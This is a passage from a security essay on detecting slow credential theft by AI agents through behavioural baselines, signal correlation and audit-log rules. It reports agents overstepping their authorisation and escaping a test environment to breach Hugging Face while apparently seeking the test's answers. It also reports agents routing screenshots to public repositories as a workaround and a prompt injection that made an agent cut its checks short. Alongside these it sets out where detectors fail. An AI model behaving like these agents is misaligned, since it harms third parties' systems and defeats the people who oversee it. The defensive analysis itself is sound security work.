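The opposite error occurred with the coding assistant that NordLayer observed. Over three weeks, it accidentally sent a whole secrets file to an outside AI service in 10 sessions. The project's instructions had directed it to that file. According to TechRadar, the assistant eventually wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing the secrets.

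This account comes only from NordLayer, which sells the tool that observed the session, AI Scout, as a way to reveal and control this kind of activity, according to TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*.

Repetition made the leak look normal. A novelty signal on the assistant-file pair would have fired only in the first session, and an analyst who investigated it would have found instructions to read that file. The ten sessions averaged about one every two days over three weeks, so a count of reads would have shown no sudden rise. A baseline learned during those weeks would have included the leak from the start, as with the vault thief who was active before learning began.

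The assistant didn't need to hide or to remember a plan. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika told TechRadar that agents don't retain rules between sessions. An agent that starts each session with the same instructions and no memory of its last mistake is likely to repeat it. Regular access is therefore good evidence of a workflow but does little to show that the workflow is safe.

The pattern changed once, when the assistant found no secrets file and read all the computer's environment variables instead. A novelty signal on that command might have fired, though agents also print these variables for legitimate reasons, such as debugging a failed build. A fixed check on outgoing text would have been more reliable. A program that checks each message to the AI service against a list of known secrets can raise an alert in the tenth session as easily as in the first, because it doesn't come to treat a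 repeated leak as normal. NordLayer says AI Scout can inspect, redact or block sensitive prompts before they are sent.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes a similar leak of images that the security company Glow reported. Agents could not attach screenshots to changes in private code repositories, so they put the images in public ones. In one case the workaround became a written skill, and many agents began using it for every development ticket. A baseline learned from those agents would have classified public uploads as normal.

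A baseline built from an agent's past behaviour may include access that nobody approved. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports on a survey by 1Password, which sells credential management tools, of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data they weren't approved to access. Forty percent of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. One administrator called the audit trails for non-human accounts "basically nonexistent", so that company would have had little data for building a baseline. Where logs exist, a defender should compare them with a list of approved access before treating the recorded activity as normal.

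### Does an agent have a stable normal?

All of this assumes that an agent behaves consistently enough to have a baseline, which researchers dispute. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue against this assumption for agents at financial institutions. A language model samples its output at every step, so the same prompt can lead the agent to use different tools in a different order. The agent chooses its tools while it works and may pass tasks to other agents. The model's supplier can also change the model without the customer doing anything. A test of an agent's behaviour therefore covers only the paths the agent took during the test.

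*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence for the opposing view. It measured how often agents overstepped their authorisation across four runs of the same tasks. The standard deviation of this rate between runs was below 0.02 for every model. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs on average. The exception was Llama-4-Maverick, at about 44%, which also rarely completed its tasks.

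This consistency helps a defender predict an agent's behaviour, but it also means that an agent that takes too much today will probably do so tomorrow. The NordLayer assistant fits this pattern. A defender can learn a baseline from stable behaviour, but if the agent was already exceeding its task, the baseline will consistently include that excess as normal.

The dispute arises partly because people have different agents in mind. A program that checks for expiring certificates every night may make nearly the same tool calls for months, while a general coding agent may adjust a web page in the morning and move a database in the afternoon. Only some of this variation matters for detecting theft. The coding agent might reach the database through ten different sequences of commands and use the same password each time. A profile of the credentials it uses can therefore be stable even when a profile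 of its commands is not, at least until someone gives it a new project.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also propose a baseline for the agent's written reasoning. A separate model turns the reasoning from each run into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The baseline is the average vector from a set of approved runs, and the monitor measures the angle between this baseline and the average vector from the latest 100 runs. The baseline needs at least 500 approved runs for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the least risky.

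The uncertainty in that comparison depends on 1/*n* + 1/*T*, as in the vault example, but with runs in place of days. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that ignoring the difference between the two sample sizes could trigger alerts for about 90% of normal high-risk agents. With a corrected threshold, their monitor passed all ten normal agents in a simulation and flagged all seven altered ones. But the vectors were synthetic and the alterations were large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. A thief who misuses one run in 100 would barely move the average, and the theft might not appear in the stated reasoning.

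### What TraceAegis learned and missed

In *TRACEAEGIS*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested profiling on agents with narrow jobs. Their system, TraceAegis, learns only from the order of tool calls and each tool's input and output, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can log.

One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up valid symptom keywords, finds the departments that match them, then fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis assigns each tool to a level according to its place in this sequence. Orthopaedics and psychiatry share a level because the agent can consult them in either order. TraceAegis then splits each run into short units, such as the steps that lead to orthopaedics. Finally, a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a visit to orthopaedics.

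A new run raises an alert if it contains an unfamiliar unit or a familiar one under the wrong conditions. Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs followed unfamiliar sequences, and the rest followed familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

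The results below are for the language model DeepSeek-V3, with and without a TraceAegis profile. The published scores don't list the false positives, but they imply these approximate numbers:

| Result | Clinic agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal runs caught with a profile | 289 of 300 | 280 of 300 |
| Abnormal runs caught without one | 233 of 300 | 227 of 300 |
| False positives with a profile, per 300 normal runs | 10 | 21 |
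| False positives without one, per 300 normal runs | 15 | 12 |

With a profile, overall accuracy was 96.5% for the clinic and 93.2% for purchasing. The profiles clearly helped, but all 20 misses for the purchasing agent were familiar sequences with the wrong content, the cases in these tests closest to slow theft. False positives would also be a problem in practice. If one run in 1,000 were a theft, the clinic detector would probably flag it, along with about 33 legitimate runs.

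Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's testers planted 140 abnormal sequences, and TraceAegis caught 132 of them. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. This agent also followed a mostly fixed workflow, with five stages. The results don't include a false positive rate.

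The tests did not include a credential store, a theft spread over many sessions, a change of model or tools, or a general coding agent. TraceAegis might struggle to detect the theft of one extra credential, because its instructions for comparing conditions allow extra items. If an agent that normally requests a deployment key requests that key together with a payroll password, TraceAegis might still count the request as a match because it includes the usual key.

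TraceAegis also assumes that new data can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones. A profile built this way keeps accepting sequences that only a previous version of the agent used. Each update can therefore widen the range of accepted behaviour, giving a thief more sequences to imitate.

Chu concludes that current frameworks for running agents do not maintain behavioural baselines across sessions, which is the basic requirement for detecting slow changes. The missing features include tamper-evident logs covering many sessions, a baseline for each deployment, and a way to tell malicious changes from legitimate adaptation. Chu also says that most published evaluations of defences omit false positive rates. Without those rates, it is hard to know whether a detector that works in a test would be usable at a company with thousands of runs a day.

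### A baseline for each task and version

A defender can keep a separate baseline for each of a coding agent's tasks, such as reviewing changes, updating packages and deploying releases, because behavior varies less within each task than across all of the agent's work. Reading the production password might be normal during a deployment but suspicious during a review. The system that starts the run should label the task, since a hijacked agent could describe a theft as a deployment.

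The label should also include the agent's version. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives, as equivalent to a change of model. They suggest storing a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each approved prompt and suspending the agent if the running prompt's hash differs. A defender could record the model version and list of tools in the same way.

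Building a separate baseline for each kind of task takes longer. An agent with 20 runs a day reaches 500 runs in 25 days. If its runs are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each kind takes 250 days to reach 500 runs, and the agent will probably have changed by then. Sharing data between similar agents shortens the wait, but only if they run the same version and do the same work.

### Which program started the read

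Process ancestry can help separate an agent's actions from those of ordinary malware. PowerShell looks the same whether a browsing skill or an email attachment started it, but the chain of programs above it is different. A defender can use that chain to choose the right baseline:

```
on each credential read by process p:
    a = nearest known coding agent above p in the process tree
    if there is no such agent:
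        apply the ordinary malware rules
    else if (a, version of a, program of p, credential) is new:
        alert
    else if a package installer is above a:
        alert
```

The rule extends the OpenClaw signal for a new process by recording which agent was responsible. It would flag the GStack skill the first time it decrypted browser data, then accept later decryption by the same version. A new skill or a legitimate update would cause a false positive.

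The last condition is necessary because malware can start an agent itself. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malicious software packages that searched the victim's computer for coding agents to help find secrets. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem* notes that such an agent could already read anything the developer could. The agent's name in the process tree would also make the theft look more legitimate. The condition would also flag a developer who deliberately runs an agent from an installation script.

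Process ancestry is even less reliable when an agent installs a malicious package, because the malware runs as a descendant of the agent. Exempting everything the agent starts would therefore exempt the malware too. Sophos suggests tuning some rules for known agent behaviour while keeping others active for actions that are risky whoever performs them. Rules for detecting browser password decryption seem to belong in the second group, even if they interrupt some work.

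### Resets and blind periods

After an update, the old baseline may no longer match the agent's behavior. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent whenever its model version changes, discard the baseline, and build and test a new one before letting the agent resume work. They allow no exceptions for the two riskier tiers. This avoids running the agent unmonitored, but the company can't use it until the new baseline is ready.

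If a company instead keeps the agent running and learns the new baseline from real work, the monitor is blind until it has collected the 500 runs. At 20 runs a day, that takes 25 days, so with an update every 60 days the monitor would be blind about 42% of the time. A theft that begins during a blind period also becomes part of the new baseline. Companies often announce new models publicly, so a thief may know when to start.

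Volume signals suffer most because they need so much history. Take the vault with 40 normal reads a day, and suppose that each update changes the normal rate enough to make the old data useless. The best plan is to spend half the time between updates learning and the other half watching. If *C* is the number of days between updates, the smallest theft with an even chance of detection by the end is 2*z*√(*λ*/*C*) reads a day:

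| Days between updates | Smallest theft with even odds of detection |
|---|---|
| 30 | 7.1 reads a day |
| 60 | 5.0 reads a day |
| 90 | 4.1 reads a day |
| 180 | 2.9 reads a day |
| 365 | 2.0 reads a day |

With updates every two months, a thief who makes two reads a day will probably never stand out in the total. Fixed rules and honeytokens still work during a blind period.

A defender also has to know that an update has happened. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers change model weights, safety policies and the systems that run the models without changing the address that customers' programs call. The baseline can then go out of date with no new version number to trigger a reset.

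Replaying a fixed set of tasks can reveal such changes. *RADE* (2026) recommends running the same requests on the old and new versions and measuring the share whose outcome differs. Outcomes are broad types, such as answering, refusing or authorising an action, and the paper notes that the measure misses changes in content within a type. For credential theft, the outcome could be the set of credential profiles the agent reads in each task. The replay should use dummy secrets, and a defender can repeat it daily to catch unannounced updates.

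Some differences will appear even without an update. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure how much responses to the same prompt normally vary before they can judge a change. Suppose a defender replays 200 tasks twice on the old version and gets different outcomes on eight. If ten differ between the old version and the new one, the update may have changed nothing. If 60 differ, the defender should inspect those tasks and rebuild their baselines, but may be able to keep the other baselines.

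Replay is better at confirming which credentials an agent reads than how often it reads them. In the vault example, two extra reads a day would stand out only if the normal rate stayed steady to within about 1.6%. If reads vary independently between the old and new versions of the agent, confirming that the rate is that steady would take more than 7,000 reads from each version, as many as the vault's agents make in six months. A defender can therefore often keep the list of familiar credentials after an update, but will usually have to relearn the normal rate of reads.

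## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026, found by combining weak signals

A company can build baselines for its own coding agents but not for someone else's. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models collected service credentials inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face through its dataset-processing service, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face found the intrusion by combining signals that meant little separately.

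Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Eleven days later, its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) added a technical timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), and Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* counts only 56, or 0.3%, that sent data out. The intrusion lasted four and a half days, which is too short for slow exfiltration, but the detection problem was similar because those 56 actions were hard to find among thousands of failures, as a slow thief's reads are among legitimate ones.

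Hugging Face's detector never had all 17,600 actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed them from the agents' own logs. Its staff retrieved these logs, which few victims ever obtain, from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, then matched them with the platform's logs.

### From the first credential to containment

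The credential thefts are easier to date than the detection:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action, still outside Hugging Face |
| About 11 July, early morning | Agents obtain secrets from a dataset worker |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Agents take control of a machine in a cluster |
| 11 July, 21:23 | Agents join the company's private network with a stolen key |
| 11 July, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives them administrator access to several clusters |
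| Time not given | The security system raises an alert but doesn't page anyone |
| Probably 13 July | Staff recognise the intrusion |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after staff cut network access |

The exact times on 11 and 13 July come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The time of the first credential theft is an estimate. Hatagale says the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and counting back from the last action gives the early hours of 11 July.

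The disclosure gives no time for the first alert, and neither do the detailed accounts by noze, Hatagale and ZenML (*Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach*, 2026). On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The agents had gained administrator access late on Saturday, so they kept it for up to 39 and a half hours. Without the alert time, outsiders cannot tell how much a prompt response would have shortened that access.

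Hugging Face contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking the Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

### Early signals that led nowhere

Early in the intrusion, the agents repeatedly tried to make Hugging Face's servers fetch internal addresses. The servers blocked these attempts over several days without alerting anyone. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* explains that security systems often file such blocked attempts as informational, so nobody looks at them. Writing for the training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face reviewed, also says that each early probe on its own fell below the thresholds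 for escalation.

The more serious failure came later, when the system seems to have detected the attack but rated its urgency too low. According to ZenML, several layers of the security stack produced signals, including analysis of running programs and the central log system. An AI agent combined them into a coherent sign of attack, but the rating was too low to page the staff on call. The security company Miggo gives the same explanation. By contrast, noze reports that the signals were never combined while the attack was running. The disclosure supports ZenML and Miggo, since it says that correlating signals flagged the compromise.

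The weekend probably made this worse, since 11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The State Department's alert in 2023 was also only moderate priority, but its analysts investigated it anyway.

### What is known of the triage

Hugging Face's anomaly detector uses a language model to triage security telemetry, the stream of records from its machines and services, by separating signals worth attention from daily noise. The pipeline also looks for connections between those signals. The disclosure doesn't specify which model did the triage, which signals the pipeline combined or over what period. It also doesn't give the number of false positives, so an outsider can't judge whether the pipeline would suit a company with fewer analysts.

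A small calculation shows why combining signals can work. Suppose that on any day a thief holds one in 100,000 of a company's service credentials, and that each weak signal is 20 times as likely for a stolen credential as for a normal one. If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds of theft by 20:

| Weak signals on one credential | Probability that it is stolen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
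| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 62% |

Four signals together are clearly worth an analyst's time, though one alone isn't. But the detector has to group them, because if it files them under four different machines, they remain separate events at 0.02% each.

The weak point of combining signals is that they may not be independent. When engineers move a service to a new cluster, it may use a new address, run a new program and read new secrets on the same afternoon. These three signals then share one innocent cause, so together they are little more evidence of an intrusion than one alone. A language model might recognise the move from a change ticket, but it can also misjudge the result, as the low priority here suggests.

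Hugging Face used language models again after detection, to analyse the logs. The commercial models it tried refused to process real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own machines. The agents had split, compressed and scrambled the data they stored. According to noze, a plain text search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A filter that checks outgoing text for known secrets could have caught the repeated leak that NordLayer observed, but it would miss secrets encoded this way.

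### The credential signals

Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines in units called pods. Each pod has a service account, a non-human identity whose permissions should match the pod's job. The agents moved from one service account to the next, and the cluster's audit log can record many of those steps.

Elastic matched the intrusion to detection rules in its own product. It sells that product and did the matching afterwards from public accounts, so the exercise doesn't show that the rules would have caught the agents in time. Elastic itself says it isn't claiming complete coverage. These are the closest rules on its list, with a likely weakness of each:

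| What the agents did | Closest Elastic rule | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read secrets in a worker's environment | Environment Variable Secret Collection | The legitimate dataset program did the reading |
| Requested new tokens for service accounts | Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API | Clusters request such tokens routinely |
| Read cluster secrets with a service identity | Kubernetes Secret get or list from Node or Pod Service Account | Some services need to read secrets |
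| Read cluster secrets in quick succession | Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects | One object can hold many secrets |
| Used a machine's own cloud identity | AWS EC2 Role GetCallerIdentity from New Source AS Organization | Calls from the machine's usual network look normal |
| Joined the private network | Potential Tunneling via Tailscaled | It can't see machines outside the company |

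The first theft would have been especially hard to catch. A malicious dataset configuration made the dataset program read a local file containing its environment variables and return the contents as if they were data. No new process started, so a novelty signal based on the program and the file's usual reader might have missed the theft, as it would miss a malicious OpenClaw plugin.

A service identity reading secrets outside its role is a better signal than the number of secrets it reads. A program that converts datasets, for example, has little need to read the key to a private network. Detecting such reads requires a list of the secrets each identity should read, which a defender can take from the services' configuration and compare with past logs. Hatagale reports that one secret object contained 136 keys, including the private network's key and the credential that later gave access to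 several clusters. A thief could take all 136 in a single read, so a limit on the number of objects read would not have triggered an alert.

Denied requests are also a useful signal, because a finished service rarely requests resources it isn't allowed to access. If denials were independent, an identity that averages one a day would have about a one in nine million chance of receiving ten or more in a day. But a service with an expired password may retry thousands of times, so a high count can be a false positive. Counting the different resources that an identity failed to reach avoids most of these false positives, because the broken service repeats the same request. Elastic lists rules for denied requests, but the one for service accounts looks for an unusual client name, which a thief can forge.

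### One credential on several clusters

At 22:43 on 11 July, the agents used a credential belonging to a connector, an internal service that gives access to clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly shared this credential between clusters and put its account in system:masters, Kubernetes' built-in administrator group. According to Hatagale, the agents gained administrator access to two clusters within one second of each other.

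Judging by their names, none of the Kubernetes rules on Elastic's list detects one credential appearing on several clusters. Such a rule might not have helped if the connector normally used that credential on every cluster, because the pattern would already have been in its baseline. The unusual part would have been the machine or program that presented the credential.

Sharing one credential across clusters had made it more valuable to steal and its theft harder to detect. Hugging Face has since given each cluster its own credential. Any use of one cluster's credential on another is now illegitimate by definition, so a fixed rule can flag it without any access history.

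The agents also stole a signing key and used it to make their own valid identity tokens, much as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's key. A baseline for each token cannot detect these tokens, because every forged token is new. The defender has to group tokens by the account they name or check them against a register of tokens the identity system issued. ZenML reports that Hugging Face added tools that flag tokens used from unexpected origins.

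### Why the source address is a poor key

Many detectors keep a baseline for each source address, which works for an office computer that keeps its address for months. According to ZenML, the agents worked from sandboxes, temporary machines that each started with a random name and freshly downloaded tools. A new machine has no history, and it may be gone before it does enough to cross a limit.

Take an invented case. A service makes 200 independent requests a day from two addresses. A thief steals its credential and makes 600 requests in one day from 60 temporary machines, ten from each:

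| Events grouped by | Normal day | Day of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Address | About 100 requests from each of two addresses | Ten requests from each of 60 addresses with no history |
| Credential | 200 requests from two addresses | 800 requests from 62 addresses |

A limit of 150 requests per address would never trigger an alert. An alert on every new address would fire 60 times, but a company that starts 500 temporary machines a day would also get 500 false positives a day. Grouping the requests by credential shows a total 42 standard deviations above normal and an increase from two addresses to 62.

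The advantage is greater against a slow thief. If the thief makes only ten requests a day and uses a new machine each day, no address ever makes more than ten requests. By the formula from the vault example, the credential's total request count has an even chance of revealing the theft after about 19 days, while a signal for new pairs of credential and address can fire on the first day. If the service itself keeps changing machines, the defender can use the network's owner or the cluster instead of the exact address, but a thief working inside the same cluster would then evade that signal.

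The private network shows the same effect, with Hatagale counting 181 enrolments during the campaign. Each one could look like a new device joining, but many enrolments with one stolen key would stand out in a list sorted by key. However, noze describes the 181 as devices that the agents could reach, which would weaken the example. The key was also tagged for build automation, and such keys may legitimately enrol many short-lived machines, so the count needs a baseline.

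Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a smaller intrusion with clearer numbers. The security company Sysdig observed it on 10 May 2026. An attacker, apparently using an AI agent, sent requests with two stolen cloud credentials through 11 network addresses. Grouping by address splits the requests into as many as 11 small histories, while grouping by credential leaves two. Elastic has a rule that detects this pattern by looking for an AWS access token used from several addresses.

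### Following a theft from one credential to the next

Grouping by credential can also miss this kind of theft, because the agents kept changing credentials. They used a worker's identity to reach a machine's identity, then used that to reach a secret object containing keys to other systems. A detector that treats each credential separately may find only one or two weak signals for each.

A defender can link them through the reads. If one identity reads a secret and somebody then uses that secret in an unfamiliar way, both events belong in the same investigation:

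```
on each read of secret s by identity a:
    for each credential b stored in s:
        remember that a read b, and when

on each use of credential b:
    if the address, program or cluster is new for b:
        for each identity a that read b in the last 30 days:
            add this event to a's group
```

The rule needs the secret store's audit log, the logs of the services the credentials open, and a list of the credentials in each secret. On 11 July, it could have linked the read of the 136 keys to the enrolment in the private network and the access to several clusters. It would also link a legitimate deployment tool to every new service the tool sets up, so an analyst would need to give such tools a higher threshold. The rule would miss links involving credentials that the agents took from memory or environment variables, because these leave no read in the secret store.

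Elastic similarly recommends pairing signs of credential collection on a machine with cluster and cloud audit logs. To illustrate the result, it replayed the intrusion through its own language-model tool for grouping alerts, using public details and mock data. The replay included no normal traffic from Hugging Face, so it can't show how many false groups the tool would have produced. Hatagale suggests that other defenders replay the actions against their own detectors and note the number of the first action that triggers an alert. They would also have to run the same detectors on ordinary work to count false positives.

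### How long to remember a weak signal

The busiest day of the intrusion, 11 July, contained 7,677 actions, so even a correlation window of a few hours would have held many signals. A slow agent might produce one signal a week, in which case a detector that discards each signal after a day would never have two to combine.

A longer memory finds more thefts but also collects more coincidences. Suppose a company has 1,000 service credentials and watches for five kinds of weak signal. It raises an alert when three different kinds occur on the same credential within the window. If the signals are independent, the expected number of innocent credentials flagged in a 90-day quarter is:

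| How often each signal occurs on a normal credential | One-day window | Window of the whole quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 days | 0.0009 | 5.6 |
| Once in 100 days | 0.9 | About 670 |

When signals are rare, a rule that combines them over a whole quarter gives analysts about one false positive every 16 days, which seems manageable, but the same rule flags two thirds of the company's credentials if the signals are ten times as common. A defender who wants to catch slow theft by combining signals should therefore try to make each signal rarer before extending the window.

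Hugging Face may have had signals in May that were worth keeping until the July intrusion. The researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts by 13 May and were using them to send Hugging Face oddly formatted files. Researchers found no evidence that this earlier attempt succeeded. Two outside experts agreed that the activity was consistent with OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it had disclosed the 13 May event. Wiedermann-Moeller found the wider probing only after OpenAI published its August report on the July intrusion.

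The credential thefts of 11 July came 59 days after the attempt on 13 May, so a quarter-long window would have covered both. Grouping events by credential probably would not have linked them, because the agents used hijacked user accounts in May and mostly the company's own service credentials in July. Both attempts involved strange files sent to Hugging Face's servers, so a history kept for the service that processed those files might have connected them.

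## The ARTEX intrusion of 2026, from leaked secret to key vault in five minutes

The agents inside Hugging Face's systems had administrator access for up to 39 and a half hours before staff shut them out. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft disclosed a much faster theft. An agent found a leaked application secret, signed in with it and began taking data from a key vault within five minutes of starting its search. An analyst could hardly have read an alert in that time, let alone acted on it. If the theft were slow, the same alerts could arrive early enough for an analyst to protect most of the vault's contents.

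Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, the attack-testing framework, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets, which are passwords that programs use to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Anyone who has an application's secret can sign in as its service principal, the identity that represents the application in an organisation's tenant (its part of Microsoft's cloud).

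An ARTEX operator only has to set a goal. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, one agent breaks the goal into milestones, and a planning agent gives short tasks to worker agents, which run real commands. The workers add what they find to a shared map, which the planning agent uses to choose the next tasks.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article from the secret-scanning company GitGuardian, attributes the five-minute theft to an ARTEX agent. According to Cybersecurity360, Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general, so the link to ARTEX is less certain than the headlines suggest. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average.

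### What the logs show

The agent searched public GitHub, found the secret and signed in as the service principal. It then sent the vault a batch of requests, which failed because they used the wrong API version. About 28 seconds later, requests with the right version succeeded.

Infobae reports that Microsoft considers such sequences of changing requests compatible with adaptive problem-solving. But a simple script that tries each API version in turn would leave similar entries, so they are only moderate evidence that a language model was choosing the requests.

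If the five minutes ended with the first successful read, each event left this much time to prevent it:

| Event | Where it appears | Time left before the first successful read |
|---|---|---|
| Search for secrets | GitHub's records, not the victim's | Five minutes |
| First sign-in by the intruder | Entra's log of service-principal sign-ins | Between 28 seconds and five minutes |
| Burst of failed vault requests | The vault's audit log, if it is on | About 28 seconds |
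| First successful read | The vault's audit log, if it is on | None |

The sign-in was valid, so a rule that counts failed logins would have missed it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a different kind of ARTEX attack that such rules do suit, in which a group guessed passwords for Microsoft 365 accounts. The group made more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. Even at that peak rate, the guessing would have taken at least 52 minutes.

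That group went from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI gave the same figure in its alert of 13 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports that the FBI drew on Microsoft's data, so the alert should not count as independent confirmation. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* adds that the three-hour figure applies to the fastest cases.

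The failed vault requests were a better clue than the sign-in, since a finished service rarely requests the wrong API version. A rule could look for several such failures by one identity within a minute, though it would also fire when a developer installs a faulty update. Many detection rules also run on a schedule, and one that runs every five minutes has only about a 9% chance of running during a particular 28-second gap.

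### Rules for the first reads

Elastic's *Azure Key Vault Unusual Secret Key Usage* (2025) is a novelty signal for the last event in the table. It alerts when a user principal retrieves a secret, key or certificate for the first time in a set number of days. Its description mentions only user principals, so defenders would need to test whether the rule covers applications. Like Elastic's similar rule for AWS, it would not alert on an application that reads the vault every day.

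The rule runs every five minutes, according to Elastic. If the agent reads two secrets a second from a vault with 400 credential profiles, as in the earlier example, it finishes in 200 seconds. Even if log entries arrive instantly, the agent will have taken an average of 267 profiles by the time the rule runs, and all 400 in one case out of three.

Elastic's *Azure Key Vault Excessive Secret or Key Retrieved* (2025) looks for a burst of reads instead. Elastic warns that service accounts and applications that often use the vault may cause false positives, and agents normally use these identities. The rule runs every eight minutes, so in the same example, it would run too late more than half the time to save anything.

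Elastic notes that both rules need the vault's optional audit log. *Hunting the APIM Classic compromise with the logs you have* (TobyG, 2026), written after attackers gained access to another Azure service in 2026, provides searches for defenders who had sign-in logs but no vault logs. In the ARTEX case, such a defender might find the intruder's sign-in but not the vault reads that followed.

### What a late alert costs

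If a thief takes *r* secrets a day and an alert arrives *D* days after the first read, the thief has taken about *rD* more by then. For the vault with 400 profiles:

| Delay before somebody stops the thief | Two reads a second | Two reads a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 300 | 0.003 |
| One hour | All 400 | 0.08 |
| One day | All 400 | 2 |

A novelty signal would therefore stop the slow agent after a secret or two, although it is nearly useless against the fast one. As with the State Department's rule, this works only if an analyst doesn't dismiss the first alert. CUSUM on the vault's total reads would take about 61 days to catch the same slow agent.

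ARTEX agents are easy to notice for now. According to Help Net Security, they send bursts of varied requests, retry quickly and, by default, don't try to hide their activity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed" but warns that future ones may not. None of the steps from GitHub to the vault has to be done quickly, so once an agent has a working secret, its operator could tell it to read one vault entry a day.

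Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes a slower intrusion, in which an attacker, Storm-3168, used two Azure service principals. One carried out more than 300 discovery operations in about 15.5 hours, roughly one every three minutes. The other attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes. A limit designed for bursts might have missed the discovery phase. If the discovery came first, an alert on the identity exploring unfamiliar resources could have given the defender most of a working day to respond.

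### How Entra learns what is normal for an application

A cloud provider can build baselines that its customers would struggle to build themselves, because every sign-in passes through its servers. Microsoft does this in Entra ID Protection, a service that looks for compromised identities. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the service takes 2 to 60 days to learn how a software identity signs in, though the details may have changed since.

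The profile covers the network address and the network it belongs to, the country, and whether the address belongs to a hosting company. It also covers the client software, the resource that the identity wants to use and the type of credential. In outline:

```
for each software identity i:
    learn the usual values of the properties above (2 to 60 days)

on a later sign-in by i:
    if one or more values are unfamiliar for i:  alert
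```

This is a novelty signal like the State Department's rule about unfamiliar applications, but with a separate history for each identity. In the five-minute theft, the intruder's network was probably new to the application, and the vault may have been too. The credential type would have looked normal if the application usually signed in with that secret. The client software is weak evidence because attackers had already begun to vary it, along with their addresses, before Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) appeared.

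A legitimate change can cause the same alert. If a company has 1,000 software identities and each moves to a new network or changes its client software once a year, the company will get about four false positives every working day. Because programs sign in so often, the alert gives a time for the suspicious activity but doesn't identify the particular sign-in, which the analyst still has to find in the log.

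The service evaluates software identities after they sign in, so the alert cannot stop the sign-in that caused it. Customers can set a policy that blocks later sign-ins by applications rated high risk. However, a successful sign-in gives the intruder an access token that typically works for about an hour, and the theft took five minutes.

Late in 2025, Microsoft also previewed detections for agents that have their own identity type in Entra. These flag events such as access to an unfamiliar resource, a spike in sign-ins and failed attempts to reach resources. They are promising signals of a hijacked agent, but they would not have applied to the five-minute theft because the intruder signed in as an ordinary application.

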